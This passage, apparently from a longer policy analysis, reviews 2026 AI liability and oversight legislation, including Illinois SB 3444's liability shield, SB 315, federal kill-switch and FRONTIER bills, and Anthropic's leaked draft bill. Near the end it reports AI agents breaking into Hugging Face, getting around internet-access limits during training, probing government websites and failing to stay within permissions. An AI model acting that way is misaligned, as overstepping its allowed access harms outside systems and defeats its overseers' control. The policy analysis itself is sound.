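A court can make a developer pay for harm regardless of its voluntary policies, unless a legislature has granted it a liability shield. In spring 2026, OpenAI testified for an Illinois bill containing such a shield, and Anthropic opposed the bill. The dispute is informative because the two companies have similar products and were responding to the same bill.

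### Who pays, and how much

Up to three parties may be involved when a model harms someone. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a product, and the user decides what to do with the product. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. In the earlier hospital example, the user is a criminal who has probably disappeared.

Courts usually divide responsibility by percentages of fault. Suppose the hospital lost $10 million, and a jury blames the criminals for 70% of it, the developer for 20%, and the hospital for 10% because it had ignored a security update. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so the hospital collects $2 million from the developer. Under joint and several liability, the developer owes $9 million and can try to recover $7 million of it from the criminals.

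States differ on whether each defendant pays only its own share of the damages or can be made to pay all of them. California lets a victim collect all economic losses from any one defendant at fault. Amodei's November 2026 formula, which divides responsibility by fault, seems to limit each defendant to its own share. If he meant that, a Californian hospital attacked by untraceable criminals would recover less than it can under current law.

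The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) and the nearly identical *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), both bills from February, would let people sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken warranties. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it materially and substantially changed the product, or if it deliberately misused the product contrary to the warranty, causing the harm. A bank that retrained a loan tool on its own records might therefore be liable as a developer, unlike one that installed the tool unchanged.

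### The legal routes

A hospital that sues an AI developer for negligence over a cyberattack must prove that the developer was careless and also deal with the fact that a criminal carried out the attack. American courts often excuse a defendant when a stranger's crime comes between the carelessness and the injury. They make an exception when the conduct was careless because such a crime was likely, as when a landlord leaves a lobby door unlocked after a string of burglaries. A developer that tests its models for hacking ability, and whose chief executive gives speeches about cyberattacks, will struggle to argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable.

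Product liability depends more on the product than on the company's conduct. A victim typically proves a design defect by showing that a safer design, such as a filter that a rival already used, was feasible at reasonable cost. Lawyers still disagree about whether software is a "product" under American law. Many states also don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, so a hospital that lost only revenue might recover nothing.

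Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, where reasonable care cannot remove a serious risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has argued for extending it to advanced AI. He also proposes that courts add punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. If an accident that did $1 million of damage had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $50 billion, the extra award would be about $50 million. The company would then pay for the larger risk while it still had the money, which partly solves the problem of collecting damages from a bankrupt developer.

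Section 230, the law that protects online platforms, could block some claims, but it covers only information that someone else provided. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information counts as its provider, and a company whose model writes a paragraph appears to be at least partly responsible for it. The counterargument is that a chatbot only rearranges its users' words and other people's writing, as a search engine does. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that argument during a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, and the two lawmakers who wrote Section 230 have said that it does not cover generative AI, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

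California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, also stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The University of San Diego (2025), in a letter urging Governor Newsom to sign the bill, pointed out that an AI has no bank account or insurance, so victims would otherwise have nobody to sue. Defendants can still dispute causation or foreseeability.

### The argument over downstream misuse

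Opponents of developer liability point out that many parties contribute to a disaster. The criminal chose to attack, another company may have stripped out the safeguards, and the hospital may have neglected its own security. If developers pay for all the damage, everyone else has less reason to be careful. The best reply is that courts already divide fault, as in the $10 million example. The real disagreement is over whether the victim or the developer should bear the share of someone who cannot pay.

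Developers also say they cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. That is a good objection to strict liability, which would hold them responsible even for harm they could not have foreseen. It is much weaker against negligence, which excuses harm that a reasonable company would not have anticipated. The leading developers do anticipate some misuses, since their own safety frameworks name biological weapons and cyberattacks as dangers to guard against.

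Open-weight developers raise an objection that is harder to answer. They cannot recall a published model, so fear of a lawsuit over a stranger's modified version might stop them from publishing at all, which would hurt the researchers and small firms that rely on their models. Supporters of liability reply that publishing is a choice, and that a court applying the negligence formula would count the lost benefits as part of the burden of taking precautions. But a jury would do that weighing years later, and a small developer may not want to risk the company on the result.

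Supporters of liability stress, as Anthropic did in 2024, that developers control the safeguards. Only the developer can change how a model is trained, and while it hosts the model it can also screen requests and cut off suspicious accounts. The best reply is that a developer can control the safeguards without knowing what a user intends. A security engineer and a thief may type the same question about a flaw in hospital software. If the developer must pay whenever its model helps the thief but earns little from helping the engineer, it will make the model refuse both.

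Supporters add that developers can insure themselves and spread the cost across their customers, while insurers would charge careless companies more. But insurers price risk from past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies.

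Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power in 1957. It capped plant operators' liability, but in exchange they must help fund compensation for victims. They have to buy private insurance and, under later amendments, pay into a common pool after an accident.

### What SB 3444 would have done

The Illinois shield offered victims no such fund. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on 4 February 2026. Under the text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it:

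- had not caused them intentionally or recklessly;
- had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- had published a transparency report at the time of release.

The bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations or more than $100 million of computing power. A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to come about through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

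The shield was therefore narrower than most press accounts suggested. Criminals who directed a model to take hospitals offline would usually have fallen outside both categories, so the hospitals could still have sued. The shield also would not have blocked a case like the one mentioned in Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, in which the family of a school shooting victim alleges that ChatGPT advised the gunman on firearms and timing.

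Where the shield applied, it was easy to qualify for. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, its thresholds and the actions it might take, and no official had to approve it. Developers had to follow the protocol only until release, so a developer that later stopped monitoring its model would not have violated this condition. A developer also needed no new documents for a model it reasonably expected to be no riskier than one it had already evaluated.

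A company with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's Code of Practice or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. OpenAI had done both. A company could also qualify by complying with another state's similar framework, so a developer might have gained immunity in Illinois by following California's SB 53, which it already had to obey.

Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, while carelessness means failing to see a risk the company should have seen. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, but any competent laboratory would know the test was too easy to pass. The model passes, the developer truthfully reports the result, and 150 people later die. The table shows whether their families could recover damages from the developer, assuming they can prove causation.

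| Developer's conduct | SB 3444 | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a sound test | No | No | Yes |
| Carelessly used a poor test, but followed its protocol | No | Yes | Yes |
| Knew the test was worthless and released the model anyway | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the threshold, a careless developer could also have owed less when more people died. If courts valued each death at a hypothetical $10 million, the developer would owe $990 million after 99 deaths and nothing after 100.

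Defenders of the shield could argue that lawsuits deter least when the harm is too large for the company to pay for, which may be true of a pandemic. The argument is weak for a $1 billion threshold, because Anthropic was about to raise money at a reported valuation of $900 billion.

The argument about many hands doesn't justify the second category at all, because if a developer's own agent escaped and did a billion dollars of damage, there might be no user or deployer to share the blame. In a similar but much smaller incident the same summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

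### OpenAI's support and its reversal

OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified in favor of SB 3444 in April. She argued for a federal framework instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to Quartz (2026). A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available. PPC Land described this as a shift by OpenAI from resisting restrictive bills to promoting a permissive one.

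Anthropic opposed the bill within days. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That was an overstatement, since the shield covered only two kinds of mass harm and excluded recklessness. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would gain near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little. Anat Lior, who studies AI liability at Drexel University, said that a company's state of mind doesn't normally affect its liability for highly dangerous activities. Experts also told Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass, so neither company was risking much by taking a position.

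In mid-May Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that OpenAI did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill as a step towards common national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

This explanation is hard to accept. The bill required publication only as a condition of the shield, so a supporter who was neutral about the shield had almost nothing left to support. Cunningham had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer. The bill's two alternative ways to qualify for the shield, through the EU code or a federal agreement, were also the two that OpenAI had proposed in an August 2025 letter to Governor Newsom. In that letter, the company also warned against a liability regime that might drive startups out of California. It had already asked the White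 House for liability protections in March 2025.

Niedermeyer's account has some support, because the bill would have lapsed once federal rules overlapped with it, which fits her testimony about a national framework. A reader commenting under Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, suggested instead that the sponsors had filed the most favourable text they could to leave room for negotiation. On that reading, the shield was an opening bid, though OpenAI had still backed it.

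SB 3444 never left committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records four successive deadlines for it, and on 22 May the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills. BillTrack50 (2026) showed no later action by mid-July. OpenAI disowned the shield after a month of criticism, a week before the bill stalled, so it gave up very little. The change is still evidence that the company did not want to defend the shield in public.

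### From SB 3261 to SB 315

Anthropic preferred Illinois SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required large developers to write and follow a plan capable of preventing unreasonable catastrophic risk, and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from using or releasing a model that posed such a risk. SB 1047 contained a similar ban, and Anthropic gave that bill only lukewarm approval.

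SB 3261 would have required large chatbot providers to publish child-safety plans and report incidents. The attorney general could have sought up to $50,000 for each violation of the act, or up to $1 million if the violator was a large frontier developer. It was not a liability bill, and it would have given the family of a harmed child no new right to sue. Some coverage nevertheless treated it as the opposite of SB 3444, and Munis reported that it would make developers liable if a model seriously harmed a child.

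Legislators carried much of SB 3261 into SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed in the same testimony in which it disowned the shield. The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. A trade group opposed the bill, and Google, xAI and Meta did not respond to questions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). TechNet objected to the bill's audits because no national standards existed for them, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July with Anthropic representatives present, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

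The Illinois General Assembly's final text raised the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The penalties apply to missing documents, false statements, skipped audits, unreported incidents and failures to follow safety frameworks. They do not apply to releasing a dangerous model in itself, which SB 3261 would have banned.

Legislators added a clause to SB 315 ruling out private lawsuits under it, and another clause preserves every right and remedy that victims have under existing law. The bill therefore leaves liability for mass harm unchanged. California's SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to Scott Wiener's office. OpenAI and Anthropic could both support leaving liability unchanged, though at the start of the spring OpenAI had backed a bill that would have reduced its own liability.

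### Federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed both limiting AI developers' liability and creating new grounds to sue them. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect a developer when a doctor, lawyer or other professional relies on its product and makes a mistake that hurts a client. In return, the developer would have to publish technical documentation, including the model's known failures, and keep it up to date. A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed fraud or deliberate misconduct.

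The RISE Act's liability shield has a better rationale than SB 3444's, because a trained professional can check the model's answer before it harms anyone, whereas no comparable person protects the public from a pathogen. A doctor who prescribes a fatal dose on a chatbot's advice is still liable for malpractice.

In September 2025, Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would settle whether a chatbot is a product by classifying AI systems as products. Victims could sue in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings, and developers could not use their terms of service to waive those rights. Altman declined to endorse this kind of federal right to sue when Hawley suggested it in 2023. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal also introduced a bill in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230.

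None of the six leaders is known to have endorsed the AI LEAD Act. The companies' recorded positions are mostly general, such as the requests Google and OpenAI made to the White House in 2025.

Anthropic's general position is the clearest. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its June framework that obeying a federal regime "should not itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". It also asked Congress to leave state statutory and common-law claims alone. Even a presumption would have been valuable, because a victim would have had to start by proving that the company had not been careful. Anthropic already follows most of the rules it proposes and would have been among the first to benefit from a safe harbour, so it did give up a protection, though one it did not yet have.

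### What companies plead in court

Individual lawsuits against AI companies test their public statements about responsibility. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed any harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. It noted that its terms forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to bypass its safeguards.

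OpenAI also argued that Section 230 barred the claims, although Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that the company was not claiming that kind of protection. His answer did not bind OpenAI's lawyers, who normally plead every available defence because they may lose one they leave out. One line in a filing also does not prove that the company thinks the law ought to protect it. But a victim who had relied on Altman's testimony would not have expected OpenAI to raise this defence.

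In Florida, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son's death. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words, and Google argued that it had not made or run the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

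OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025 after ChatGPT falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. The company relied partly on its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

An AI developer can cite its terms of use and warnings when its own users sue. Those defenses would be much weaker against a hospital attacked by a criminal using the developer's model, because the hospital never opened an account. The developer would then have to argue that the criminal was responsible or that it could not have foreseen the attack.

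### Whether anyone has asked for more than negligence

None of the six leaders appears to have endorsed strict liability. Amodei's standard is reasonable care, and the California bill Musk supported used the same standard. Altman named no standard when senators asked him.

The closest thing to an exception is Anthropic's July 2024 proposal that developers with inadequate safety plans share liability for catastrophes. That rule would still have been based on fault, but it would have removed the defence that a developer owes no duty to prevent a stranger's crime, making it stricter than negligence law as some courts might apply it. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, which contain no such rule, and its June 2026 framework relies on fines and limits on release without proposing strict liability or compulsory insurance.

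An executive can fear a catastrophe and still oppose strict liability, because it makes careful companies pay for accidents that no precaution would have prevented. That objection does not justify shielding careless companies from liability. This distinction matters more for Zuckerberg's position than for his rivals', because he cites "significant liability" as a reason to trust each lab to set its own pace, and a law like SB 3444 would remove much of that liability for the worst disasters.

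## Proposals to let government block or shut down models

Lawsuits come after an injury, so liability leaves the decision to release a model with its developer. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal law eight days apart. Both companies wanted mandatory testing by outsiders, but they disagreed about whether the government should be able to stop a developer from releasing a model that the testers considered dangerous.

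### OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed assigning the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already evaluates models by agreement with developers. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

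CAISI would also have a legal deadline. If it missed that deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the law allowed 30 days (an invented figure) and four companies submitted models in the same week. If CAISI could finish only two evaluations in time, the other two models could be released before the government had finished testing them.

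In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares the blueprint's title, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology called this the point where "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory". Khan argued that the rule would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggested extending the deadline in such cases. Publicity and later lawsuits may be enough to discipline a company over ordinary risks, but they cannot undo a pandemic. Khan accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate reason to avoid a single government censor, though avoiding one removes the only hard stop.

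The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks once the federal framework was in place. Khan warned that Congress could easily pass the override first and leave a gap, because there is no accepted way yet to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems.

Three years after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, when models were much closer to the level he had in mind, OpenAI proposed an agency with no power to block releases. The company's best defence is that a new institution needs to earn credibility before it gets more power, and OpenAI did want CAISI to be able to take on new responsibilities later.

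Anthropic's framework would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic described four situations in which an agency could act:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
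- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly;
- the developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards running.

The agency could then seek fines, bar the company from releasing further covered models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

However, Anthropic listed these powers under "possible approaches", separately from the provisions it recommended, and wrote that policymakers could begin with something lighter. It also listed ways to limit the agency, such as making it sue for every remedy or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk. Amodei went further in his own essay, published alongside the framework, writing that releases "should be blocked or reversed" if models did not meet high safety standards.

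Hassabis's July proposal for a standards body is the nearest equivalent from a Google executive, but it would leave any slowdown to the companies.

OpenAI did not add a blocking power to its proposals in September. The only gate in Lehane's post is one OpenAI set for itself, an alignment test before wider internal use of its Astra model, although Stanciuc listed "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the rules OpenAI wanted from Congress. For federal law, Lehane referred readers to the June blueprint. He wanted governments to agree on shared safety bars for when development should "slow or stop", but did not propose letting an agency stop a company that ignored them.

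### The June order against Anthropic

The government blocked Anthropic's best models two days after the company published its framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department told it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, citing national security. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). It presumably had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and customers got the models back the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

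The order relied on export control law, which governs transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply that law to the mere use of a model. The law does not require the independent evaluation that Anthropic had just proposed as the basis for blocking a model.

Anthropic complied but argued that the cybersecurity problem was less serious than officials claimed. Amodei called the concern vague and blamed a misunderstanding, though he maintained that the government should have the authority to restrict dangerous models, according to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026). Compliance is weak evidence of willingness, since the company was under an order. His continued support for the power is better evidence, because its use was hurting his company at the time and he could have dropped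 the idea with little embarrassment.

Officials also asked OpenAI that month to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI could legally refuse, so the request was a much weaker test of its attitude to blocking authority than the Commerce letter was of Anthropic's.

### The bills in Congress

In July, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, based on their June discussion draft. It would let the commerce secretary issue an "emergency order" to suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The law firm counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Because the power covers internal use, the secretary could act before a dangerous model was released, which neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's blueprint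 would allow.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test. The bill would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. SB 1047 had a similar full-shutdown clause but let the developer decide when to use that ability. The new bill would let the Homeland Security Department order developers to use it, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

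Two descriptions of the bill differ on when the department could act. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, refers to systems that could cause catastrophic harm, while Crowell & Moring refers to systems that have caused certain catastrophic incidents. If the law firm is right, officials could limit a disaster only after it had begun.

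The table compares these bills with the companies' proposals, including a draft bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers in the autumn. A dash marks a point that is unclear from the law firms' summaries.

| Proposal | Who decides | What triggers action | Internal use | Penalties | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | The developer | A planned release triggers testing, but no finding can block it | Periodic outside assessments | "Enforceable consequences", with no amounts | Overridden on frontier safety |
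| Anthropic's framework, June | An agency, or a court at its request | Missing or poor evaluations, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Covered in risk reports, but unclear for blocking | Fines that rise with revenue and repeat violations | Kept unless federal rules match the framework's strongest measures |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The commerce secretary | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Covered | Up to $1 million per violation per day in the June draft | Overridden on frontier safety |
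| AI Kill Switch Act, July | The Homeland Security Department | A catastrophic incident, or perhaps the risk of one | — | — | — |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk above set thresholds | Probably covered | — | Overridden on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating another bill on catastrophic AI risks. Sources quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought it was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the November midterm elections. The talks have been linked to a duty of care, which would make developers legally responsible for failing to take reasonable care. Officials could not use it to block a model's release unless the senators added that power.

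### Anthropic's draft bill, clause by clause

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October. The company had been offering it to a small number of congressional offices as a legislative version of the June framework, but the two differ in several places.

| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that justify blocking | Biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated research that speeds these up | Biological weapons, cyberattack, and a model's escape from its developer's control |
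| Level of risk | A significant risk of catastrophic harm despite safeguards | A foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Missing or poor evaluations | Grounds for barring further releases | Not grounds for blocking a model |
| Who can order a halt | An agency directly, or a court at its request | Only a federal judge in Washington, D.C., at Commerce's request |
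| Other federal agencies | No ban on their acting | Barred from suspending a model |
| An evaluator's finding of danger | Enough for the agency to seek a remedy | Reported to Commerce within 72 hours, but Commerce must make its own case |
| Who can be an evaluator | Standards, with licences, ratings and random assignment as options | Anyone who registers and certifies themselves |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review, and perhaps wider rule-making | No power for Commerce to set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
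| State law | No override without a federal regime that meets or exceeds the framework's strongest measures | Overrides frontier safety laws and stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

The bill's numerical thresholds attracted the most attention. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not act against a model likely to kill only a few people. That is true of the bill's blocking power, though victims could still sue. The thresholds mirror California's SB 53, and the June framework had already recommended defining catastrophic risk in line with that law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observed that no AI incident has yet caused $1 billion of damage, but this would not prevent a judge from acting because the thresholds measure possible harm.

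The requirement that the risk be imminent matters more. In June, Anthropic mentioned imminence only as a reason to let an agency act faster, by imposing a temporary remedy that would lapse if a court did not uphold it. The draft made imminence a condition for blocking a model at all. If evaluators found that a new model could guide a novice through growing a pathogen, that finding would be enough for the agency to seek a remedy under the framework. Under the draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, and the developer could answer that nobody was known to be planning an attack. The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent risk, but the commerce secretary would make that judgement first.

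Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reported that the court would decide every question afresh, "without deference" to Commerce or the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. A judge could still weigh that harm, as courts usually do when deciding whether to grant an injunction, but the draft's instruction would favour the developer.

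Anthropic had already offered the court route in June as one of several options, so its draft was consistent with the framework on that point. The clauses on evaluators are harder to defend. In June the company had warned of "evaluator shopping", in which developers hire the least demanding evaluator, and had suggested ratings and random assignment to prevent it. The draft would let developers pay evaluators who had certified themselves, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The fee rule does not solve this, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

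The draft would also have made the rules hard to strengthen later, because only Congress could have done so. Commerce could not have set standards, and the states whose laws the draft displaced, including California, New York and Illinois, could not have set their own. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had recently suggested that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year. Hashim called the combination indefensible for a company that expected AI to advance so fast.

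Bullock was more favorable to the draft than most critics. He called it "pretty reasonable" and thought Anthropic deserved some credit for proposing a bill, which he said other frontier labs had not done. He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information and its requirement for ongoing audits to the FRONTIER Act's provisions. Hashim also thought the draft better than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research.

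### Fear of the government or fear of the rule

The June order suggests an explanation that doesn't reflect badly on Anthropic. The Trump administration had banned the company from Pentagon contracts in February and then cut off its best models for nearly three weeks. Bullock accepted that someone who took safety seriously might still want a weaker emergency power if they didn't trust the president to use it fairly. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi read the same facts less generously, concluding that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than worried about enforcement against everyone.

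The clauses help distinguish these explanations. Requiring a judge's approval and barring other agencies from acting would both protect a company from a hostile administration. If the draft displaced export control law, which is uncertain, Commerce would have needed a judge's approval to repeat its June order. But the White House does not control state legislatures or state courts, so distrust of the president does not explain why the draft would stop them from suspending a model. Distrust only partly explains why the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. A hostile agency could abuse a licensing system by approving only evaluators who disliked Anthropic, but random assignment from a list with published criteria would have reduced that danger, and Anthropic had thought of it in June.

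Calvin argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model. A state attorney general can already ask a court to stop a dangerous activity under general laws such as public nuisance. Nobody has shown that this would work against an AI model, but the draft would have ruled out this option for catastrophic risks before anyone had tried it.

### Anthropic's reply

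Anthropic first defended the text. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented the June framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Mother Jones. In another statement, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, the company emphasised that the government would gain the ability to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Anthropic did not mention in either statement how much narrower that ability had become.

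Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, gave a longer answer, part of which appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino wrote that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law, and that some of the ideas in Amodei's September essay on slowing down were too new to write into legislation. He promised to revise the preemption clauses so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also noted that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any safety law that did not constrain state regulation.

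Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had called its preemption wording "not precise enough". That is a strange description, because the clauses would have overridden named areas of state law. The draft also fails the June framework's test for overriding state law because its evaluators are self-certified.

Cimino defended the court route, writing that Commerce should be able to ask a federal court to stop a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, "backed by an independent evaluator's assessment". This is closer to the June framework than to the leaked text, which would not require the judge to defer to an evaluator's finding. A revision matching his description would drop the imminence requirement and give evaluators' findings real weight. He promised to rewrite only the preemption language,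 though Hashim understood him to suggest that future proposals would address some of the other complaints. Amodei's November outline went further than the October draft, with a federal floor and a possible waiting period for powerful models.

### Where the companies stand on the bills

OpenAI has praised the FRONTIER Act's predecessor but has not endorsed the blocking power. In September Lehane wrote that the company expected to back legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he named neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act in his post. To support emergency orders, OpenAI would have to abandon the blueprint's rule that the government should not block releases, and Lehane gave no sign that it would.

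Anthropic's draft is the best evidence of its view of the FRONTIER Act, since the company was circulating it while that bill was already before the House. The draft shares FRONTIER's outside evaluations and most of its preemption, but replaces an order from the commerce secretary with a lawsuit. Cimino's remark about shutdown capacity is relevant to the Kill Switch Act. In it, Cimino accepted that governments may regulate whether a lab is able to turn off its models, but did not endorse a federal order to turn them off. The Kill Switch Act would burden Meta and Mistral more than Anthropic if its duty extended to published weights.

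The companies took these positions when Congress might have acted. Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. thezvi feared the company was using the last months of a Republican Congress to trade away state laws for weak federal enforcement. Democrats then won majorities in the midterms, and Crowell & Moring expected the new Congress to press for frontier safety legislation, though its scope and timing were uncertain under a Republican president.

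Anthropic may also have affected the Senate bill. In late October, the market news service Newsquawk (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to a deal before disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The one-line item, based on unnamed sources, does not specify the disagreements. Anthropic may have wanted stronger federal rules in return for preemption, as its June framework required, or the limits on government power in its own draft.

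## Company pauses and calls for a mandatory slowdown

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own work after both companies' AI agents reached outside computer systems without permission during safety tests and training runs in 2026. The best-known case was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. Congress was debating at the time whether officials should be able to stop a dangerous model. No law required either company to stop anything, so each chose what to halt and when to start again.

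### What the two companies stopped

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The two-week pause covered models that OpenAI was preparing to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after that run began, it started releasing GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model, so the August pause did not keep that model off the market for long.

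The September pause went further. After an agent got around limits on its internet access during a training run, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference with tool use means running a finished model and letting it operate other software. OpenAI could continue working on weaker models.

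Associated Press tied OpenAI's pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributed it to the model that gained unauthorised internet access. Either way, OpenAI was responding to its own failures. It promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and it reserved that judgement for itself. It is unclear how long the pause lasted.

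OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Earlier in September, the company had said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety efforts continued, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Delaying a listing hurts a company that needs large amounts of capital, but companies postpone listings for many reasons.

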